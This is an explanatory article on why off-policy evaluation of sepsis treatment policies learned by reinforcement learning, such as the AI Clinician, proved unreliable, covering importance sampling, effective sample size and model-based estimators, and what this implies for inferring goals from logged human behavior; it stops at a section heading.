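# Off-policy evaluation failures in clinical reinforcement learning, and what they imply for learning goals from logged human behavior

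## Learning from records of human decisions, with sepsis care as the example

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one way of making decisions would work, using records of decisions that people made in another way. Hospitals have many such records. For every patient, an intensive care unit stores the measurements staff took, the drugs they gave and whether the patient lived. Researchers have used these records to train programs that recommend treatments, especially for sepsis. They train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the decisions that earn the highest numerical reward. They have then estimated, from the same kind of records, that patients would do better under the program than under their doctors.

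Many of the estimates proved unreliable, for reasons researchers can now state fairly exactly. Those reasons matter outside medicine because developers also want systems to learn what people were trying to achieve from records of their behavior. The question is which of the clinical failures recur, and in what form, when a system has to infer the goal instead of being given one.

*Logged data* are records of situations, the actions people took in them and what followed, all collected before the learning system existed. Sepsis care is a good example of how researchers use such data, because sepsis is common and deadly, its treatment is a sequence of doses that staff record, and the right doses are in dispute.

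### Why the dose is in dispute

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by an infection. There are about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the main international treatment guideline. Much of the damage comes from the body's own response to the infection. Inflammatory substances widen the blood vessels and make the smallest ones leak, which leaves too little blood to fill them (Komorowski, 2019, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, a doctoral thesis). Blood pressure then drops and organs go short of oxygen.

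Besides giving antibiotics, doctors restore the circulation in two main ways, with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors. The fluids, mostly salt solutions, add volume, but a litre of salt solution expands the blood plasma by only about 200 mL, and fluid that leaks into the tissues can make the lungs and kidneys work worse. Vasopressors, of which norepinephrine is the usual first choice, raise blood pressure by tightening the vessels. Their risks include an irregular heartbeat, which is more likely when doctors use them to aim for high pressures. Doctors usually give fluids first, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low.

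How much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when, is unsettled. Prescott and colleagues suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient, and rate the evidence as low-certainty. The European intensive care society suggests 30 mL/kg as a maximum. No prospective study has compared starting volumes, and the number rests on observational data. In one such study, of 612 American hospitals, patients who received around 4 litres died less often than those who received around 1.6 or around 6. For patients who remain unstable after the first 30 mL/kg, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) accept either a liberal or a restrictive approach. Five trials of whether to start vasopressors earlier are still under way, according to Prescott and colleagues.

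*Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* (Araghi, 2026) reviews the finished trials, which mostly found no difference between fluid strategies. In CLOVERS, with 1,563 patients, 14.0 percent died within 90 days under restricted fluids and early vasopressors, against 14.9 percent under liberal fluids. ARISE FLUIDS, a 1,000-patient trial from 2026, also found no difference in its main outcome. But Araghi points out that nearly all the patients in these trials had already received substantial fluid before being assigned to a group, and that the trials compared two fixed strategies. Neither trial tested doses fitted to the individual patient. The dose may matter a lot for a given patient even if the choice between fixed strategies hardly matters on average.

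In the meantime doctors use their judgment, and their practice varies widely. Komorowski treats this variation as an opportunity. If every doctor gave the same dose to the same kind of patient, no quantity of records could tell anyone what a different dose would have done. Where doctors differ, the records contain something like a comparison. (Only something like one, since doctors don't choose doses at random.)

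### The AI Clinician

Most later work builds on or criticizes the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained it on MIMIC-III, an anonymized database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They found 17,083 suitable sepsis admissions, took up to 72 hours of data from each around the estimated onset of sepsis, and divided the data into 4-hour steps. To apply reinforcement learning, they then had to define the states, actions and rewards.

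A *state* describes the situation on which a decision depends. For each 4-hour step, the team had 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory values and treatments received. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with numerically similar values, and the group's number became the patient's state. This discards a lot of information, because the learner cannot distinguish between two patients in the same group, whatever their doctors could see at the bedside. The grouping also gave every variable the same weight, although, as Komorowski concedes in the thesis, a clinician would say that blood pressure reveals more about how sick someone is than magnesium does.

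An *action* is what the decision-maker can do in a state. Here it combines the total volume of fluid and the highest rate of vasopressor for the next four hours. The team divided each dose into five levels, "none" plus four ranges containing equal shares of the doses that doctors had given. The top fluid level starts at 530 mL per four hours. Combining the levels of the two drugs gives 25 possible actions. The model left out antibiotics, ventilation and everything else that doctors do for these patients.

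The *reward* is the number that the learner tries to maximize. Each patient's record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, and −100 if the patient had died. Every earlier step had a reward of zero. The team decided against giving smaller rewards along the way, such as for reaching a normal blood pressure. Komorowski argues that nobody knows the best blood pressure for a given patient, and trials have shown that improving such short-term numbers can go along with worse survival.

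The learner received records like that of one patient in the thesis, who passed through states 116, 116, 709, 313 and 191 over five steps while the doctors took actions 6, 8, 11, 11 and 1 (action 1 means giving neither drug). The patient then reached the state that stands for death, which gave a reward of −100. This sequence is the patient's *trajectory*. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The team multiplied each reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, so +100 received 18 steps (72 hours) later counts as about 83.

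A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The doctors' policy, which produced the log, is called the *behavior policy*. It describes how often they chose each of the 25 actions in each state. Nobody wrote it down, so researchers have to estimate it, in the simplest case by counting how often each action occurs in each state. The policy that the AI Clinician recommends is the *target policy*, whose results the researchers want to predict. It is a list of 750 entries, one recommended pair of doses per state.

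*Policy value* is the expected return if a policy were followed. Writing $\pi(a|s)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$, $T(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that the patient is in state $s'$ four hours later, $R(s')$ for the reward on arriving there and $\gamma$ for the factor 0.99, the value of starting from state $s$ is

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,[R(s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')].$$

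The value is the reward one step ahead plus the value of the state the patient ends up in, averaged over everything that might happen.

The team estimated $T$ by counting the share of times that patients moved to state $s'$ after doctors took action $a$ in state $s$. They dropped transitions seen only about five times or fewer, so that the program would choose among treatments that doctors had used reasonably often. Starting from a random policy, the algorithm computed the value of every state, switched each state to the best action given those values, and repeated both steps until nothing changed. The result is the best policy *for the model*, that is, for a world fully described by the 750 states and the counted frequencies.

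*ICU-Sepsis*, by Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, later rebuilt the AI Clinician's model as a public simulator for testing learning algorithms. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discount, so a policy's value is the probability of surviving. The doctors' estimated policy scores 0.78, the best possible policy scores 0.88, and a policy that picks actions at random also scores 0.78. The random policy may do as well as the doctors' mostly because the simulator leaves out actions that doctors rarely took in a given state, which leaves only treatments that trained doctors considered reasonable. Alternatively, the model's 750 states may be too coarse to capture what doctors know when they choose one of those treatments over another. We can't tell from the equal scores alone which explanation is right.

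### Two claims and their public versions

Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 versions of the model on different random selections of 80 percent of the patients and scored each on the remaining 20 percent. To be cautious, they kept the version whose score had the highest lower bound on a 95 percent confidence interval. They then tested it on a second database, with 79,073 admissions at 128 American hospitals.

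The first was a higher policy value. On the second database, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. These numbers are easier to judge as survival rates. Without the discount, a value $V$ corresponds to a survival probability of $(V + 100)/200$, which gives about 78 percent for the doctors and 92 percent for the program. Accounting for the discount raises both figures somewhat, which is consistent with the roughly 84 percent of these patients who left hospital alive. The team used survival to discharge instead of 90-day survival because this database recorded only deaths in hospital. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that the program would have prevented about half the deaths or more by changing the doses of two drugs that all these hospitals already used. According to the paper, attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous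 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce mortality. An effect this large would be extraordinary, and its size alone is reason to look closely at how the team arrived at it.

The second result was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's advice. The team averaged the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended for each patient, and mortality rose as that average moved away from zero in either direction. Where doctors and the program disagreed on vasopressors, the doctors had given less in 75 percent of cases. The program would have had patients on vasopressors 30 percent of the time instead of 17 percent, and would have given less fluid on average. This result is a correlation. It looks sturdier than the first because it involves no estimate of what an untried policy would do, but patients whose doctors happened to agree with the program may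 have been easier to treat. Averaging can also cancel out errors. In a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that a patient who got a litre too much and afterwards a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

The paper said that the work would need testing in clinical trials, but the publicity made bolder claims. Imperial College London's press release, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, announced that the system "made more reliable treatment decisions than human doctors" and that it matched or beat the doctor's decision 98 percent of the time. The university's biomedical research centre repeated both claims in *Trust me, I'm an AI doctor*. The 98 percent figure appears in neither the main text nor the methods of the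 paper. No record shows what would have happened to the same patient on the other dose, so a score for individual decisions can only come from the model's own estimates of how good each decision was.

Critics soon disputed the evaluation that produced the higher policy value. In its 2019 reply, the team called the system a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### Three things to do with the same log

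Researchers could use the log from the Boston hospital for at least three purposes, and the difficulties depend heavily on which one they choose.

The simplest way to learn from these records is to copy the doctors. *Imitation* means training a program to predict what the doctor did in each state. This is ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded decision as a labeled example. The training doesn't use outcomes, as *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* notes about programs that mimic clinicians, so a program that copies well also copies the doctors' mistakes. Imitation is easy to check by holding back some of the records and measuring how often the program's predictions match the doctors' decisions. Even the AI Clinician relies partly on imitation, since its evaluation needs an estimate of the behavior policy.

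The second purpose is to do better than the doctors by a stated standard. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from logged data alone, without trying out any actions. It needs a reward as well as the states and actions. In the AI Clinician's case, the hospital recorded who died, and the researchers chose to reward survival and decided by how much. The doctors' decisions no longer serve as correct answers to copy. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the feedback is different, since a patient's survival or death *evaluates* a sequence of decisions but doesn't show which decisions would have been right.

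The second purpose therefore requires off-policy evaluation. Averaging the returns of the patients in the log comes close to giving the value of the doctors' own policy, but the target policy hasn't treated any patients. A program learning a video game can play the game and count its points. A hospital can't try out half-trained policies on people, and Komorowski notes that medicine has no simulator faithful enough to replace them. Researchers must instead predict the new policy's value from data that a different policy produced. They can run the new policy inside a model fitted to the log, but then the prediction is only as good as the model. Or they can give more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble what the new policy would have chosen, but then the prediction depends heavily on how many such patients there are. With either method, the program's 84.5 is an inference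 about how patients would fare under an untried policy, whereas the doctors' 56.9 is close to a measurement.

The third purpose is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from observed behavior. The learner uses what the doctors did in each state to infer what they were trying to achieve. The +100 and −100 rewards were never in the log, because the researchers had added them. Here the learner is not given those rewards and has to infer replacements.

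Doctors' practice shows how hard that can be. According to Komorowski's thesis, intensive-care doctors adjust fluids and vasopressors to reach targets for blood pressure, urine output and similar measures, which they use as stand-ins for survival. A learner that watched them could reasonably conclude that they care about a blood pressure of 65 for its own sake, or that they care about survival and believe a pressure of 65 serves it. Both accounts may predict the same doses in the recorded situations, but they imply different treatment for a patient in whom raising the pressure does harm.

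The AI Clinician's designers faced a small version of this problem. Some patients in the records died after their doctors had judged further treatment futile and stopped it. The team reasoned that these doctors were no longer trying to maximize survival, and that a program that assumed they were would learn nonsense from their last decisions. To exclude these patients, the team had to recognize the change of goal from the drug records. Their rule of thumb was to exclude anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them by the end of the data, and died within 24 hours of that point. The rule is sensible, but to the extent that it works, it does so because the doctors who wrote it already knew what withdrawing treatment looks like and why colleagues do it.

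A system that has to infer goals starts without that knowledge. It needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions, including the errors they make. Suppose a doctor gives little fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. The doctor may want to protect the lungs, may wrongly believe that fluid won't help, or may not have seen the latest reading. Each explanation combines a goal with a belief or a lapse, and all of them fit the same recorded dose. There is a formal theory of how far more data can narrow down such explanations.

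An inferred reward is also harder to check than an estimate of a policy's value. If a hospital adopted the AI Clinician's policy in a trial, it could count the deaths and see whether the estimate of 84.5 was roughly right. There is no recorded outcome to compare an inferred reward against. Researchers can test whether it predicts doctors' next decisions, but as the blood-pressure example shows, a wrong goal can pass that test as long as the new patients resemble the old ones.

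## Importance sampling and the loss of usable data

Komorowski and colleagues obtained the figure of 84.5 by reweighting the recorded patients, a method called *importance sampling*. If a few assumptions hold, the basic version of this method is right on average. But it can leave very few patients to average over. When Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, applied it to a similar sepsis policy, on average only 25 of 3,855 patients counted at all. (Komorowski and Celi are among the authors of that paper too.)

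### Counting some patients more than others

For a single decision, the weight is the probability of the recorded action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy. Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 20 of 100 similar patients and a low dose to the other 80, and the target policy always gives the high dose. The 80 low-dose patients get a weight of 0 because their outcomes provide no information about that policy. Each of the 20 high-dose patients gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so together they stand in for all 100. If 15 of them survived, their average return on the ±100 scale is 50, which is the estimate. If the target policy instead gave the high dose half the time, the weights would be 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the high-dose patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the others.

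A stay in intensive care is a sequence of such decisions. Let $H$ be the trajectory of a patient for whom doctors made $L$ decisions. Its probability under a policy $\pi$ is

$$P_\pi(H) = P(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{L-1} \pi(a_t|s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

where $P(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$ and $T$ again describes how patients respond to treatment. Researchers know $T$ only roughly, but importance sampling doesn't need it. Dividing the trajectory's probability under the target policy $\pi_e$ by its probability under the behavior policy $\pi_b$ cancels $P(s_0)$ and every $T$, because a dose has the same effect whoever chose it. This leaves the *importance weight*:

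$$w(H) = \frac{P_{\pi_e}(H)}{P_{\pi_b}(H)} = \prod_{t=0}^{L-1} \frac{\pi_e(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The estimate is the average of weight times return over the $n$ patients in the log. With $G(H)$ for the return of trajectory $H$,

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(H_i)\,G(H_i).$$

To see why this is right on average, write out the expected value of one term when the doctors' policy generates the data:

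$$\sum_H P_{\pi_b}(H)\,\frac{P_{\pi_e}(H)}{P_{\pi_b}(H)}\,G(H) = \sum_H P_{\pi_e}(H)\,G(H) = V^{\pi_e}.$$

The doctors' probabilities cancel, leaving the expected return under the target policy. The estimator is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many logs of the same size equals the true value, but the estimate from any single log may be far off.

The derivation relies on three assumptions:

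- Wherever the target policy may choose an action, doctors must sometimes have chosen it too. This is the condition of *support*. Without it, some trajectories that the target policy would produce can never appear in the log, and the cancellation fails for them.
- The researchers must know $\pi_b$, the probability with which doctors chose each action.
- The recorded state must contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. If doctors gave the high dose to patients who looked worse in a way nobody recorded, the $T$ for those patients isn't the $T$ that the new policy would face, and the two don't cancel.

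A researcher who assigned treatments by computer, with known probabilities, could guarantee all three assumptions. With hospital records, researchers have to estimate $\pi_b$, and no statistical test can confirm the third, as Gottesman and colleagues stress.

### Trading variance for bias

The basic, unweighted estimator is very unstable. Suppose a doctor took three actions during a stay that each had a probability of 1 percent, and the target policy recommends all three. Those steps alone multiply the patient's weight by a million. Gottesman and colleagues split their data at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80 percent of the patients and evaluating it on the other 20 percent. The true value had to lie between −100 and +100, but the unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside that range.

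*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w(H_i)\,G(H_i)}{\sum_i w(H_i)}.$$

Weighted importance sampling (the basic version also uses weights, despite the name) takes a weighted average of returns that patients actually had, so the estimate can't leave the range of ±100. However, the estimate is biased. With only one patient in the log, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's return, whatever the target policy recommends. Averaged over many such logs, this gives the value of the *doctors'* policy. The bias shrinks as the log grows, and in the limit the estimate is correct, which statisticians call consistency. But the bias depends on how many patients have substantial weight, and there may be few even in a large database.

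Gottesman and colleagues warn that implausible results from the unweighted importance sampling estimator should also lower confidence in the weighted one. Both estimators use the same importance weights. The weighted estimator divides by their sum, which keeps the estimate plausible but doesn't add data from more patients.

*Per-decision importance sampling* reduces the variance in another way. A reward received at step 3 can't depend on what doctors did at step 10, so its weight needs only the ratios up to step 3:

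$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{L_i-1} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k|s_k)}\right) r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is patient $i$'s reward after step $t$. This version remains unbiased, because the ratios it leaves out have an expected value of 1. But it does nothing for the AI Clinician, whose only reward comes at the end of the stay. The last reward needs the full product, and the formula turns back into the basic one. There is also a weighted per-decision version, which divides each step's weights by their sum over all patients. It has lower variance again, and like the weighted estimator above it is biased but consistent.

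Weighted importance sampling is still in use. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used it to compare a model's recommendations with the treatment doctors gave 6,928 patients, and computed the confidence interval by resampling the patients 10,000 times. Resampling shows how much the estimate depends on which recorded patients are included. It can't show what would have happened to kinds of patients for whom the log has no treatment matching the model's recommendations, so such an interval can be too narrow when a few patients have most of the weight.

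### From 3,855 patients to 25

The AI Clinician recommends a single action per state. For a deterministic policy like this, the numerator of each ratio is 1 if the doctor did what the policy recommends and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement makes the whole product zero, so that patient's data add nothing to the estimate.

Suppose doctors agree with the policy at 70 percent of steps, independently at each step. Over 13 steps, the average length of stay in the data of Gottesman and colleagues, the chance that they agree at every step is $0.7^{13} \approx 0.0097$. About 37 of the 3,855 patients would remain, each with a weight of about 103. Over 20 steps, the longest stay in those data, about 3 would remain. Agreement of 90 percent over 13 steps would leave about 980. The number of usable patients therefore depends heavily on how much the new policy differs from what doctors do, but a policy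 that differs little from current practice has little room to improve on it.

Gottesman and colleagues found 25 matching patients, close to the 37 in this example, but those 25 stayed for 3.7 steps on average, while everyone in the example stays for 13. Short stays are more likely to match because they give the doctor fewer chances to disagree. If agreement had been 70 percent, between a quarter and a third of all patients with stays of three or four steps would have matched. The true rate was therefore probably lower, unless such short stays were very rare.

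This matters because patients who leave intensive care within a day are unlike those who stay for two. The weights can correct for the difference only if the log contains some long stays that match the policy throughout, which then get very large weights. Most samples of 25 contain none, and the estimate then describes how short-stay patients did. Never giving either drug can even come out as the best policy, because the patients who match it were less ill to begin with.

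Gottesman and colleagues also tried the deterministic policy closest to the doctors' own, which always takes their most common action in each state. Only 167 of the 3,855 patients matched it throughout, with an average stay of 6 steps. Hardly any deterministic policy could match more patients in these records. The number of matches grows in proportion to the size of the database. If the AI Clinician matched as rarely in the second database, which has 79,073 admissions, as it did in the first, about 500 patients would have counted. That would be a respectable number for a simple comparison, but most of those patients would still have had short stays.

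### Effective sample size

The 25 and the 167 are counts of patients with a weight above zero. Gottesman and colleagues call this the effective sample size, but the usual definition is stricter:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. If 25 patients have equal weights, it is 25. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 24 each have a weight of 1, it is $124^2/10{,}024 \approx 1.5$, even though all 25 weights are non-zero. It can never exceed the number of non-zero weights, and it is often much smaller.

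When researchers *soften* a policy to make more data usable, the count of non-zero weights rises much more than the effective sample size. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes a common approach, which gives the recommended action a probability of, say, 99 percent and divides the remaining 1 percent among the other 24 actions, so that no weight is exactly zero. The AI Clinician's evaluation did something similar. Suppose, in the 70 percent example, that doctors spread their other 30 percent evenly over the 24 alternatives. Softening then raises the count of non-zero weights from 37 to 3,855, but the effective sample size by the formula rises only from about 37 to about 48, because each disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 42 times smaller.

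The problem persists in newer work. Lee (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated policies on 500 patients. For the proposed policy, which uses learned value estimates to select among a language model's suggestions, the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. For a policy from a more conventional neural network, it was 1.0, with practically all the weight on one patient. Lee also limited the ratio at each step to a factor of 20, which is another way of accepting bias in exchange for lower variance. The limit changed 47 percent of the proposed policy's ratios, so the weights no longer describe the target policy very well.

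The effective sample size can also collapse when sequences are short, because two ratios with very small denominators can reduce it as much as 13 moderate ones. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied anti-clotting drugs in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was 0.21 percent of the total, or about 94 patients. Doctors had given one combination of drugs to 58.9 percent of the patients and some of the alternatives to about 2 percent. Rhee attributes the collapse to a treatment that only 2.5 percent received.

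Rhee proposes not using importance sampling when the effective sample size is below 10 percent of the log. The exact threshold is a matter of judgment, since 10 percent of a million patients would be plenty. But none of the sepsis policies above comes near it, and even the one closest to the doctors' own reaches at most 4.3 percent. According to Rhee, the AI Clinician paper didn't report an effective sample size.

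The same loss occurs outside medicine. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates how well a language model would do if it wrote $N$ answers to every question and kept the one that a scoring function ranks highest. On 3,973 mathematics questions, the effective sample size fell to about 25 at $N = 256$ and about 10 at $N = 512$. Here, too, the loss occurs without a long sequence of decisions, because picking the best of 512 answers is very different from taking the first one.

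### Dividing by an estimate

All these calculations treat the doctors' action probabilities as known. In practice, researchers estimate them by counting or by training a classifier to predict the doctor's action. The weight is divided by this estimate, so the same error changes the weight more when the probability is small. If doctors choose a dose 10 percent of the time and the estimate is 5 percent, the weight doubles. If they choose it 70 percent of the time and the estimate is 65 percent, the weight rises by only 8 percent. Rare actions also have the fewest records to estimate from, and a policy that departs from usual practice will often recommend them.

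The errors multiply too. Estimating 65 percent instead of 70 at each of 13 steps makes the final weight 2.6 times too large. Weighted importance sampling would cancel this error if it were the same for every patient, but not if it is larger for some, for example because the estimate is worse for the sickest.

Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that small errors in the estimated behavior policy can greatly distort the results of off-policy evaluation. In a simulation where an agent moves around a map for 15 steps and the true behavior policy is known, an average error of just 0.06 in the policy's probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50 percent. They also compared several ways of estimating doctors' policy from sepsis records, using the *total variation distance*. This is half the sum of the absolute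 differences between two sets of probabilities, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A neural network's distance from the doctors' actual choices was 0.213 for the least ill patients and 0.426 for the most ill. The network was often overconfident, which ordinary accuracy scores can hide because a classifier can identify the most likely dose correctly and still be badly wrong about how likely the other doses are.

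A much simpler method did better. For each patient, it finds the most similar patients in the records and counts what their doctors did. Its distances were 0.129 for the least ill and 0.199 for the most ill. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because Raghu and colleagues also used a count over similar patients, in separate data, to define the doctors' "actual" choices. Their second test is more convincing. They split the patients in two, treated the doctors' practice in one half as the target policy, estimated its value from the other half, and could then check the estimate against recorded outcomes. They used a form of weighted importance sampling that compares only stays of equal length. With a random split, the mean squared error was 2.48 for the simple method and 4.04 for the neural network. When they made the halves differ in vasopressor use, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

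Errors in the model of the doctors also distort the effective sample size, because researchers compute it from the estimated weights. If a bad model always predicted what the target policy recommends, every patient whose treatment matched the recommendation would get a weight of 1, and the effective sample size would look excellent even though the weights were wrong. A high effective sample size is therefore reassuring only if the model of the doctors is good, though a low one is still a good reason to distrust an estimate.

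To avoid tiny denominators, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes 5 percent purely random choice into its estimate of the doctors' policy. With 25 actions, this would keep every probability at or above 0.002 and every ratio at or below 500. The mixture describes doctors less accurately, since they don't choose doses at random, but it prevents the most extreme weights.

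### Fitted Q-evaluation

The alternative to reweighting patients is to predict what would have happened to them. *Fitted Q-evaluation* does so with a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return if doctors take action $a$ in state $s$ and the target policy makes every later decision. The method starts with a rough guess, such as zero everywhere. For each recorded step, in which action $a$ in state $s$ led to reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it computes

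$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a'|s')\,Q_{\text{old}}(s',a').$$

It then fits a new function to predict these values of $y$ from the state and action, and repeats. In the first round, the function learns only about last steps, where the patient's survival or death gives a reward. In the second, it learns about the steps before those, and after 13 rounds its values for the first decision of a 13-step stay reflect the outcome. The policy's estimated value is the average of $\sum_a \pi_e(a|s_0)\,Q(s_0,a)$ over the patients' first states.

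Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't use a product of ratios, so a patient whose doctors departed from the policy at step 4 still contributes every recorded step, including step 4, as information about what that action does. Lee points out that an effective sample size of 1.9 therefore isn't the amount of data behind a fitted Q-evaluation on the same records.

In exchange, fitted Q-evaluation depends on the assumption that the chosen type of function can represent the true $Q$, a condition called *realizability*. Rhee used the method as the main evaluation and still couldn't rule out that the condition failed. The method also still needs support, because the formula for $y$ uses the value of whatever the target policy would do in $s'$. If doctors never did that in similar states, the function extrapolates. The resulting estimate can look ordinary even then, without the warning that importance sampling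 gives through its weights.

Tang and Wiens compared four evaluation methods on a simulated sepsis task, where they could check the estimates against the true values. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked candidate policies best, but it took more computation because it needs a newly fitted function for every candidate, whereas importance sampling can reuse one model of the doctors' behavior. They suggest first discarding weak candidates with a method that needs less computation. According to Rhee's summary of their results, the correlation between estimated and true rankings was 0.89 for fitted Q-evaluation and below 0.3 for *direct Q-values*, the values that the learning algorithm itself assigns to its policy. These correlations measure only how well a method orders the candidates, and a method can order them correctly while still overrating all of them relative to doctors.

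Direct Q-values tend to be too high. The learner picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually one whose error is positive. Suppose all 25 actions are really worth 50 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will then average about 70. This inflated value also feeds into the estimates for earlier states. Fitted Q-evaluation never takes a maximum, because the policy is already fixed. It can still reproduce the errors that led the learner to its choices if it uses the same patients, which is a good reason to evaluate on patients held back from training.

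In about 450 training runs on the stroke data, Rhee found that direct Q-values gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation did. The true value is unknown, so this ratio only compares two estimates, and Rhee expects it to vary with the data and the algorithm. The ratio may also exaggerate the problem, because the improvements that fitted Q-evaluation found were close to zero (0.0069 under the standard reward), and dividing by such small numbers easily produces large ratios. Even the small improvement didn't hold up after Rhee changed the reward. Rhee describes reliance on direct Q-values as a weakness of several highly cited clinical papers, but the paper's own table lists the AI Clinician as having used weighted importance sampling, so this particular overestimate doesn't explain what is wrong with the AI Clinician's 84.5.

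### Combining the two approaches

*Doubly robust* estimators start from a model's prediction and use importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate for one patient is

$$\hat V(s) + \frac{\pi_e(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}\left(r - \hat Q(s,a)\right),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the model's prediction for the recorded action and $\hat V$ is its prediction for the target policy. If the model is right, the term in brackets averages to zero and the weights don't matter. If the model is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the model's error on average. For longer stays, the estimator applies the same correction at every step, working backward from the last. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the result is unbiased and can have much lower variance than importance sampling.

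A doubly robust estimator needs only the model or the weights to be right, but with sepsis records both may be wrong. If a few patients carry nearly all the weight, there is little data to correct the model, and the estimate stays close to the model's prediction. Gottesman and colleagues observed this using a discount factor of 0.95, under which the doctors' policy was worth about 30 and a policy under which every patient survived an average-length stay would be worth about 50. Their model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70, as if nobody died and patients also left in about half the usual time. The weighted doubly robust estimate was lower but still suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors'. The advantage disappeared with weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no such model.

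The divided-data test of Raghu and colleagues gives similar evidence, since adding importance weights to the outcome model did not reduce its error. When the halves differed in vasopressor use, the doubly robust estimator, which combines the weights and the outcome model, had an error of 3.90 with either model of the doctors' behavior, almost the same as the 3.87 from the outcome model alone. When the data were divided randomly, the outcome model alone had an error of 0.18, and adding the weights raised it to about 2.0.

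Other refinements are also limited by how much of the data is usable. Instead of weighting whole trajectories, researchers can weight single state-action pairs by how much more often the target policy would reach them, which avoids the long product. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a correction for such weights on simulated robots. The correction reduced the error by 80.8 percent where the effective sample size was at least half of the data, and by 74.7 percent where it was between a tenth and a half. Below a tenth, it increased the error by 16.8 percent. These weights differ from the ones in the sepsis studies, so the comparison is loose.

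The choice of method can determine the result. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset and found that the apparent performance of learning algorithms varied significantly with the evaluation metric and with how researchers set up the states, actions and rewards. One response is to report several estimates side by side. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* reports four. If the estimates disagree, at least some are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because all four depend on doctors having tried the recommended actions and on the records containing the reasons for their choices.

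## Evaluations that prefer obviously bad policies

A simple way to test an evaluation method is to apply it to an obviously bad policy. Suppose the method estimates that patients with sepsis would do better if doctors never gave them fluids or vasopressors, or chose the doses at random. Then its high score for a learned policy is little evidence that the policy is good. Researchers call deliberately simple policies like these *naive baselines*. They need no training, so testing them takes little effort.

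The test can show that a method is unreliable, but a method that passes by scoring random doses below the doctors' may still overrate a policy that is bad in a less obvious way. The test also needs a baseline that is certain to be bad. The random policy in the ICU-Sepsis simulator may not qualify, because it picks only among treatments that doctors used fairly often in the same state. A policy that chooses uniformly among all 25 dose combinations would qualify, because at any step it would give a fifth of the patients the highest level of vasopressor, whatever their blood pressure.

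### Why never treating anyone scores well

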